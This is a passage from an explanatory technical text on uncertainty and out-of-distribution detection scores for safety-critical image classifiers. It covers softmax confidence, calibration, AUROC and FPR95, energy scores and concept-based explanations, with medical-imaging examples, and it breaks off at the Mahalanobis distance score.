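# Interpretable and opaque uncertainty signals in safety-critical classifiers

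## Uncertainty scores and what it takes to read one

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as retinal scans into healthy and diseased, or machine vibration traces into normal running and a worn bearing. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activation or features. The last layer turns the final activation into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. For example, logits of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" become about 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog.

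People tend to read that 88% as a measure of how much to trust the answer, which makes it the simplest example of an uncertainty score. Such a score can matter a great deal in safety-critical work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* of a self-driving system that should raise an alert and hand control to a human when the scene is unlike anything in its training data. But the softmax output has no entry for "none of these". A cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane still divides 100% between cat and dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may even be confident in its answer if the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs.

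Researchers have proposed many other scores to fix this, but most still use internal quantities with no stated meaning. Some newer scores use properties that a person can recognize, and their designers claim that these scores therefore show why the input looked wrong. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary from two fields, the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the study of explanations.

### Three reasons to distrust a prediction

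A classifier may be uncertain because its input is ambiguous. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a "1" and a "7". Even a classifier trained on many examples of both should be unsure which it is. Uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the data is called aleatoric, and more training data does not reduce it.

An input may instead be unfamiliar. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned is epistemic, and more data of the right sort does help reduce it. An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a class absent from the training data (semantic shift) or because it shows a known class under changed conditions, such as a new scanner (covariate shift).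 *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these shifts as separate axes and gives examples from driving: a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle class, while night-time is a covariate shift, since the categories stay the same but performance may well drop.

Sometimes the classifier is also wrong about a clear and familiar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained one network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On test images from the same collections, the digit network was wrong 1.69% of the time and the photograph network 20.7% of the time. Some of those images were no doubt ambiguous, but a network can misclassify a clear image too.

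An experiment by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, suggests that a single number cannot cover all three. They trained networks on a mixture of clean and deliberately ambiguous digits, then showed them pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output (high when the probabilities are spread out, low when one class dominates) separated the clean digits from the ambiguous ones, but it took more or less arbitrary values for clothing and so could not separate clothing from digits. A second number estimates how densely the training data fill the region of feature space where the input lands. It separated clothing from digits, at least in a network with suitable constraints on its features, but mixed up the clean and ambiguous digits.

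The confusion also arises with ordinary photographs. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, contain objects from several of its classes, so a trained classifier's uncertainty about which label to give them is justified. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty-based scores to distinguish these pictures from pictures of classes outside the training set, the scores did only slightly better than guessing.

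### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A classifier can be right about an out-of-distribution (OOD) input and wrong about a familiar one. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore separated the problem of detecting whether a classifier will make an error on an example from that of detecting whether the example comes from a different distribution. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If the classifier correctly labels an ape of a breed absent from the training data, the input is arguably an outlier, but a user would want to keep the prediction. If it labels a familiar sort of bear "ape", the prediction is a failure, but because the input is an inlier, a detector scores better on the usual test of OOD detection by accepting it.

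Jaeger and colleagues conclude that scores meant to catch a classifier's errors should be tested against those errors. Under pure semantic shift, testing for errors differs little from testing for shift, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. The disagreement is mainly about covariate shift. Li and colleagues argue that in many uses a model should cope with a noisy image or a new hospital's scanner rather than just flag it. Yang and colleagues accept that for most tasks, but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical image classification, where one may want a model that declines anything that deviates from its training data. Both positions seem reasonable, and they call for different detectors. To interpret a claim that a score "detects uncertainty", a reader therefore needs to know whether its designers tested it on catching errors or on flagging shifted inputs.

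### Scores, thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

An OOD detector has two parts. The OOD score is a number that the detector computes for each input, and the threshold is a fixed cut-off. In the convention used from here on, a higher score means a more ID-like input, so the detector accepts inputs at or above the threshold and flags those below it. (Some methods compute a score that runs the other way, in which case one flips the sign.)

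Suppose a detector gives three in-distribution (ID) inputs the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs the scores 0.7 and 0.3. No threshold classifies all five correctly. A threshold of 0.5 accepts every ID input but also accepts the OOD input at 0.7. Raising it to 0.75 flags both OOD inputs but also flags the ID input at 0.6. Judging the score itself therefore requires a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

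The usual measure of how well a score separates in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots correct acceptances against wrong ones as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. For example, if three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six ID–OOD pairs. The ID input scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

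A deployed detector, however, works at one threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. The detector with the higher AUROC usually also has the lower false-positive rate, but not always. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, the same detector was best on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. For the ninth, the detector with the lower false-positive rate had the lower AUROC.

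Some papers define FPR95 the other way round, with OOD inputs as the positives. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), for example, it is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two definitions describe different operating points, so FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

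### Why an alarm needs a reason

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans through a classifier, 100 of them OOD, and uses a detector with an FPR95 of 25%. That figure is realistic for a good method. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.8% for its detector on retinal scans, the lowest of the 13 methods compared.

The detector accepts 95% of the 9,900 ID scans and flags the other 495. It wrongly accepts 25 of the 100 OOD scans and flags 75. The staff therefore receive 570 alarms, of which 75 are true.

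| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ID scans | 495 | 9,405 |
| 100 OOD scans | 75 | 25 |

Only about 13% of the alarms are genuine, but AUROC and FPR95 don't show this because they don't depend on how common OOD inputs are. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* tested with one OOD input for every five ID inputs. In a batch of 10,000 with that mixture, the same detector would raise about 1,250 true alarms and 417 false ones, so three in four alarms would be genuine. Ideally, OOD inputs are rare in a hospital, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when they are.

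A radiologist faced with 570 alarms, all with scores below the threshold, cannot tell from the scores alone which 75 are true, though the lower scores may deserve attention first. Ignoring the alarms would defeat their purpose, but treating every one as true is a burden. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) notes that each time a system declines to predict, someone has to go without the service or do the work by hand.

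A reason would help the radiologist check an alarm and decide how to respond to it. If the detector flagged a scan because a structure typical of the predicted class seemed to be missing, the radiologist could look for that structure. If it is plainly there, the alarm is probably false. If the alarm is true, the right response depends on the cause, and a new disease and a dirty lens can produce the same low score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that different shifts call for different interventions, so one might clean up a noisy input, discard it, or retrain the model.

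Some of the 495 "false" alarms may concern familiar scans that the classifier got wrong. If it misclassifies 2% of ID scans, it gets 198 wrong in total. A radiologist would be glad to have these flagged, even though the OOD count treats each flag as a mistake. Giving a reason for the alarm might help here as well, since it could show that the diagnosis was doubtful rather than the image strange.

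### Concepts and sparse autoencoders

The reasons behind an uncertainty score must be given in terms a person can understand. Pixels work poorly for this, and so do raw activation values, most of which mean nothing to a person individually. Chhetri and colleagues raise this problem for OOD scores in general, which can work well and still rely on internal signals whose semantic meaning is opaque. The proposed remedy is the concept, a property that a person can recognize, such as "furry skin" or "pyloric opening" (the outlet of the stomach), tied to some direction, unit or output of the model.

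The most common way to make this connection is with a concept vector. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its entries. A concept vector is a direction in that space, and the concept score of an input measures how far its activation extends in that direction. If $\phi(x)$ is the activation for input $x$ and $c$ is a concept vector of length one, the concept score is the inner product $\langle \phi(x), c\rangle$. With a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, while an activation of (−1, 1) scores 0.2. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The method assumes that the network represents the concept as a direction in this space, which Choi and colleagues describe as a common and implicit assumption of the field.

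Where do the directions come from? Researchers can collect labelled examples of a concept and look for a direction that fits them, or they can let an algorithm find directions and name them afterwards. A popular tool for the second approach is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features out of many. It works in two steps:

1. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $s(h)$, the sparse code, in which almost every entry is zero.
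2. A decoder rebuilds the activation from that code. It stores one direction $d_i$ for each entry, multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results, together with a fixed offset $b$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i s_i(h)\, d_i$$

Suppose only entries 7 and 52 of the code are active, with values 1.5 and 0.5. The activation is then roughly $b + 1.5\,d_7 + 0.5\,d_{52}$, and we can ask what features 7 and 52 stand for. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately while keeping the code sparse. Chhetri and colleagues enforce sparsity with a penalty on the total size of the code. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues instead keep the $k$ largest entries and set the rest to zero (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026).

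Nothing in this training refers to human-recognizable properties. The hope is that sparsity makes each feature correspond to one thing that people have a word for. The features get their names after training. Karmacharya and colleagues gave a vision-language model the 25 training images that most strongly activated a feature and asked it what they had in common; Chhetri and colleagues gave a clinician a similar task. A name obtained this way is a hypothesis about the feature. It summarizes the images that activate the feature most strongly, and the feature may also respond, more weakly, to images that the name does not fit.

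### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

Suppose an alarm comes with the explanation "no pyloric opening". The phrase makes sense to a gastroenterologist, but the detector may have fired for an unrelated reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard terms for this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

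Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation than without it is not enough either. In their example, a fictional system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

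A false explanation of an uncertainty score is a problem even if it improves decisions. Nice-looking highlights tend to accompany correct answers in familiar data, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant for cases where such patterns may break down. An engineer who relies on a false explanation to repair the detector will also repair the wrong thing.

Because an explanation simplifies the model, it will always differ from the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness. Researchers have devised several tests of faithfulness, most of which change the supposed reason and observe the effect on the output. With uncertainty scores, one must also ask whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier's answer or to the detector's decision. A set of concepts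 may account well for why the classifier answered "dolphin" but omit whatever made the detector reject the picture.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Writers call an uncertainty score interpretable on at least three different grounds, and much confusion comes from running them together.

An uncertainty score can be interpretable in the sense that the number has a stated meaning. A calibrated probability is the clearest example. Of all predictions given a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. One can check this against data, and a user knows what to expect. But this holds only for a particular population of inputs. If a classifier labels pictures of airplanes "cat", none of those answers are correct, whatever probability it gives them. Yang and colleagues add that adjustments that help a score separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs can make it meaningless as a confidence.

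A score may also have parts that a person can name and inspect. For example, a detector might add up how strongly 20 named features respond to an image. A user can see which features are missing, even though the total, say 4.7, is meaningful only relative to the threshold. A calibrated probability has a clear meaning as a number, but it has no parts that the user can inspect.

Alternatively, a separate method can afterwards offer an explanation of why the score came out low, while the score itself stays as opaque as it was. Such an explanation needs a test of faithfulness, but so does a score that is the sum of named parts. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. The parts may add up exactly to the score but have the wrong names, in which case the user reads a false reason from a transparent formula.

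Four questions therefore apply to any uncertainty score, whatever its designers call it.

1. **What does the number measure?** It might be doubt between known classes, distance from the training data, or the absence of expected concepts. An answer such as "uncertainty" is too vague to use.
2. **What would change it?** A user who knows that a sharper image would raise the score, or that a new disease would lower it, can do something about an alarm.
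3. **Can a user check the reason against the input?** "No pyloric opening" passes, because an endoscopist can look. "Feature 52 was inactive" does not, until someone has given feature 52 a name that holds up.
4. **Has anyone shown that the reason drives the score?** A good detection rate does not show it, and neither does an expert's agreement that the concepts make sense. It takes an experiment on the score itself.

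## Softmax confidence

Softmax confidence, or MSP (maximum softmax probability), is the probability that a classifier gives to its own answer. For a classifier with $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax function gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, and the score is the largest of these:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{MSP} = \max_k\, p_k$$

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every value positive, then divides by their sum so that the results add up to one. For logits of (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the softmax confidence is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. The formula works on any list of numbers, and one method for sensor data applies it to distances from known patterns instead of logits.

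A detector built on this score needs no further training and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this detector in 2016 to catch both a classifier's errors and OOD inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat.

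In Hendrycks and Gimpel's original experiments, softmax confidence separated right answers from wrong with an AUROC of 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100. It also separated the CIFAR-10 test photographs from pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes with an AUROC of 95%. Results on text varied more. When they trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and tested it on five others, the AUROC was 75%. It was only 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles and tested on blog posts, though they note that these posts were unusually close to the training data.

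The probabilities were often much too high. The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, and its wrong answers on real digits averaged 86%. Yet the same score separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If most real digits get 99% and most noise gets 91%, a threshold of 95% works well, even though 91% is far too high for noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax probability is misleading as a direct measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs.

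### What the number discards

We can see what the score measures by dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the largest exponential. If $m$ is the predicted class, then

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq m} e^{-(z_m - z_j)}}$$

Only the gaps between the winning logit and the others appear here. Their overall level has dropped out. Here are five sets of logits for a three-class problem:

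| Logits | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| (12, 11, 10) | 0.67 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.67 |
| (8, 8, 0) | 0.50 |
| (20, 10, 0) | over 0.999 |

Suppose a large logit means strong evidence for a class. An input with logits (12, 11, 10) then shows strong evidence for all three classes, and one with logits (1, 0, −1) shows hardly any for any class, but both get a softmax confidence of 0.67. A handwritten digit halfway between a "1" and a "7" might have logits (8, 8, 0). The classifier has seen many examples of both digits, and the evidence for each is strong, but the confidence is only 0.50. A detector that flags low confidence would flag this familiar digit before the input with logits (1, 0, −1). Multiplying the logits (2, 1, 0) by ten preserves the order of the classes and the proportions between the gaps, but raises the confidence from 0.67 to almost 1.

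Large logits may not mean strong evidence in a given network. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which adding ten to every logit does not change, so training does not force the overall level of the logits to carry information. In practice the level often is informative, which is why the energy score and the largest raw logit can do better than softmax confidence.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) point out in *CORE* that some information is lost even in computing the logits, because the last layer projects the features onto one direction per class and discards everything at right angles to it. Suppose a network has two features and class directions of (1, 0) for cat and (−1, 0) for dog. Feature vectors (2, 0) and (2, 50) then both produce logits of 2 and −2. A value of 50 for the second feature might be highly abnormal, but no score that uses only the logits can detect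 it.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the consequence geometrically. An input far from every class the network knows can still get high confidence if it falls well to one side of the boundary between two of them, while a familiar input near that boundary gets low confidence. The problem gets worse when the training data contain misleading correlations. If most of the dogs stood on grass and most of the wolves on snow, a classifier may rely partly on the background. It may then label a cat on grass "dog" with high confidence and assign low confidence to a dog on snow.

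The full list of probabilities is more informative than the maximum. A doctor who sees 50% for each of two diseases can look for the signs that distinguish them. But when a scan is unfamiliar to the classifier, the list only divides probability among diseases that the scan may not show.

### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

For a large family of networks, moving far from the training data has much the same effect as multiplying the logits by ten. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

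1. Each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so the logit of class $k$ has the form $z_k = \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$.
2. A finite network has finitely many on-off patterns. These patterns divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own $v_k$ and $a_k$. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.
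3. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outward along a straight line. It cannot leave a convex region and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
4. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$. Let $m$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. The gap between its logit and any other then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, apart from a constant.
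5. Softmax confidence depends only on these gaps. As they all grow without limit, it approaches 1.

The proof assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in the last region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also leaves out the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly.

For example, suppose the three values of $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the constants are zero. The softmax confidence is 0.37 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.67 at $\alpha = 10$ and over 0.999 at $\alpha = 100$. The network has learned nothing about inputs at that distance, and its confidence rises only because the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$.

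Rescaling the logits afterwards doesn't help. If we divide them all by ten, the confidence in this example still passes 0.999, but at $\alpha = 1000$ instead of 100. Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Every bump fades to zero far from all the examples, so the logits become equal, and so do the probabilities. The overconfidence therefore comes from the architecture rather than from softmax alone.

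Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit. To test the idea, they multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the four networks they tested still gave over 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images.

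They also trained networks to be uncertain about noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the share of overconfident answers in the same test from 99.9% to 3.4%. For unfamiliar photographs, the AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.1% on house numbers but barely changed on CIFAR-100, going from 85.6% to 85.2%.

The theorem covers networks whose logits are linear functions of the input within each region. It does not cover vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, because they rescale their features inside the network. Vision transformers can still be overconfident, because they too can place an unfamiliar image far from a class boundary.

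### Calibration and temperature scaling

The probabilities can also be wrong for familiar inputs. To measure how far a classifier is from perfect calibration, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sorted its predictions into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

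$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\, \bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are correct, and 40 predictions with 65% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

Guo and colleagues found errors of this size in many networks of the time, usually because the networks were overconfident. A network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, while a much older and smaller design had 4.9%. They attribute the overconfidence to training, which continues to reward confidence after the network has learned to classify nearly all the training images correctly. In one training run, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

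Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying softmax. With $T = 2$, logits of (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0), and the confidence drops from 0.87 to 0.67. The predicted class stays the same because the division doesn't change the order of the logits. An engineer finds the best $T$ using labelled examples that the network did not train on, which takes a fraction of a second. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

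This gives the number a meaning that a person can use only if the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues assume. Suppose 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct at the hospital where the engineer chose $T$. At another hospital with a different scanner, only half of the answers given with 80% confidence might be correct. The fitting procedure doesn't rule this out, because it used no scans from the second hospital.

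Good calibration also doesn't make a score a good detector. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that population, but its score cannot distinguish one input from another. Temperature scaling may not change the order of the scores much either. It never changes the order with two classes, though it can with more. For example, logits of (8, 8, 0) get a lower confidence than (1, 0, −1) at $T = 1$, but a higher one at $T = 8$, 0.42 against 0.38. Because the engineer chose $T$ to fix the probabilities, any improvement in the order is accidental.

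### What has changed in newer models

Some newer image classifiers are underconfident, rather than overconfident like the networks of 2016 to 2018. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the same pattern in older image classifiers but not in three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The newer models were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, mostly because its probabilities were too low. An older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%.

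On ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs with the same classes, the ECE of the newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Hekler and colleagues attribute the newer models' improvement largely to one error offsetting another. A shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which brings an underconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy. How close it gets depends on the size of the shift.

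Temperature scaling removes this accidental margin. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar photographs from 9.4% to 1.6%. On heavily corrupted images, however, every recalibration method that Hekler and colleagues tried made EVA's calibration worse. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points at the two highest of five corruption levels. Calibrating a current model on familiar data may therefore make it less reliable on the inputs that matter most for safety.

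The effect of temperature scaling also differs between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured it on large models for satellite and other geospatial images. Under the strongest shift, temperature scaling reduced calibration error for some models and increased it for others. For one model, DOFA-Base, the effect reversed between the mildest shift and the strongest. Hekler and colleagues found that results on web photographs did not carry over to medicine. On four sets of biomedical images, convolutional networks (the older style of image classifier) were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

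Training methods may improve calibration more than corrections applied after training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method had a lower ECE than most alternatives on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at every level of corruption. However, these images still belong to classes the model was trained on, so some of its answers can be right. For an image of a new class, every answer is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence would be zero, which softmax cannot produce.

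Softmax confidence is now a mediocre but fairly steady detector of OOD inputs. Yang, Kim and Bahk compared it with many other scores on five combinations of network and training data. Its AUROC averaged 79.2% and ranged from 74.4% to 85.0%. The largest raw logit averaged 81.0%, and their own method 84.9%. A popular score that uses distances to training examples averaged only 72.7%, because it fell to 44.8% on one vision transformer. Yang, Kim and Bahk found that logit-based scores were the most consistent family across architectures. Even so, the average FPR95 of softmax confidence was 71%, so at the usual threshold it would accept most OOD images.

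### Good on one medical collection, near chance on two

The steadiness did not extend to medical images. In their June 2026 comparison of detectors, Chhetri and colleagues trained a vision transformer on some classes of each of three medical collections and used the remaining classes as OOD inputs. These are the results for softmax confidence and for the largest raw logit of the same networks:

| Images | Softmax AUROC | Softmax FPR95 | Largest logit AUROC | Largest logit FPR95 |
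|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 50.99% | 97.20% | 63.64% | 67.90% |
| Retinal scans | 51.81% | 96.38% | 83.84% | 38.08% |
| Histopathology (tissue slides) | 92.23% | 32.36% | 93.37% | 23.81% |

Softmax confidence works well on tissue slides, but on the other two collections it performs about as well as guessing. In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 scans, of which 100 are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 96.38% would flag about four of the OOD scans and 495 familiar ones, while flagging 5% of all scans at random would catch five OOD scans on average.

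The retinal result is the most instructive because the largest logit did much better than softmax confidence. The logits evidently contained information about which scans were unfamiliar, and softmax lost it, possibly because the information was in the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes.

Rounding can also make softmax confidence rank errors poorly. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, and at that precision gaps of 20 and 30 between the top logit and the rest both give a confidence of exactly 1, so the two inputs tie although their logits differ. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happens often with confident vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, moving from 32 to 64 bits raised the AUROC of softmax confidence for catching errors from 85.9% to 94.9%, with no change to the network. They recommend the higher precision, or temperature scaling before the softmax,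 for any use that depends on ranking. It is unclear from the medical figures alone whether rounding played a part, but anyone who gets a result near 50% should check for it before blaming the score.

A user cannot tell from the score which situation applies. A confidence of 0.97 looks the same on a retinal scan as on a tissue slide. To find out, the user would have to test the detector on OOD examples from the same setting, but a hospital cannot collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input it might receive.

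### When every error counts

People still use softmax confidence partly because it is good at a different task, catching a classifier's errors whatever their cause. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with competing methods on this task. They measured the error rate among the predictions that the detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds, so a lower score is better. A strict threshold accepts few predictions, ideally with few errors, and a loose one accepts nearly all of them.

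One study tested confidence measures on six image collections, covering familiar images, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes and new classes. No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across this range. ConfidNet, which adds a component trained to predict whether the classifier is right, had an average error rate of 14.3% on familiar wildlife photographs, against 6.2% for plain softmax confidence.

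Results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 show a limit to the advantage. The comparison is with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes (from CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 21.9% |

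Softmax confidence outperforms feature distance in three of the four cases. The exception is new classes, the case that most tests of OOD detection examine.

Later work has not overturned the view that softmax confidence is a serious competitor. Li and colleagues reject the idea of detecting OOD inputs with an ordinary classifier, but they still describe such simple scores as highly competitive, even on the more careful recent benchmarks. The near-chance medical results show that these scores are not competitive everywhere.

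Softmax confidence can detect errors well yet perform poorly on some OOD inputs because the two tests measure different things. When a classifier gets a familiar or slightly altered image wrong, it has usually confused two known classes. Their logits are then likely to be close together, and softmax confidence measures that gap. Li and colleagues call doubt about which known label is right "label uncertainty" and distinguish it from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. An image of a new class may lie far from any boundary between known classes, so there may be no label uncertainty to measure. The tests also differ on whether a detector should accept a correct answer on an unfamiliar input, such as the ape of a new breed.

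Which detector catches more errors depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the hospital's classifier misdiagnoses 198 familiar scans and another 100 scans that show a disease it never learned. Detector A catches 70% of the familiar errors but only 4% of the new disease, while detector B catches 20% of the familiar errors and 75% of the new disease. If both raise the same number of alarms, A is the better error detector, because it catches about 143 of the 298 wrong answers and B catches about 115, even though A misses 96 of the 100 scans showing the new disease. If 200 scans showed the new disease instead of 100, A would catch about 147 wrong answers and B about 190.

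## Energy, feature distance and other internal scores

Softmax confidence does not depend on the overall level of the logits or on the feature information that the last layer discards. The main proposed alternatives use one or both.

### Energy

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The energy score used here is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that a high energy means an unfamiliar input. For logits of (2, 1, 0), the exponentials add up to 11.11, which gives a score of 2.41. Adding ten to every logit adds ten to the score, so (12, 11, 10) scores 12.41, while softmax confidence is 0.67 in both cases. The digit halfway between a "1" and a "7", with logits of (8, 8, 0), scores 8.69, well above the 1.41 for an input with logits of (1, 0,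 −1), which has hardly any evidence for any class. A detector using energy would therefore flag that input before the digit, reversing the order given by softmax confidence.

Energy equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the softmax confidence. Energy therefore exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log K$ for $K$ classes, or 1.1 for three classes, and the difference is close to zero when the network is confident. This is why the two scores gave identical results on the endoscopy images and retinal scans of Chhetri and colleagues.

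If large logits mean strong evidence, energy measures the total evidence for the known classes. But it uses only the logits, so it gives the same score to the feature vectors (2, 0) and (2, 50) in the earlier cat-dog example. Energy also does not fix the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. In the earlier example, moving the input outward changed the logits from (0.2, 0.1, 0) to (20, 10, 0), which raises the energy score from 1.2 to 20.

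### Distances in feature space

Other scores compare the input's features with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class average:

$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = -\min_{c}\; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

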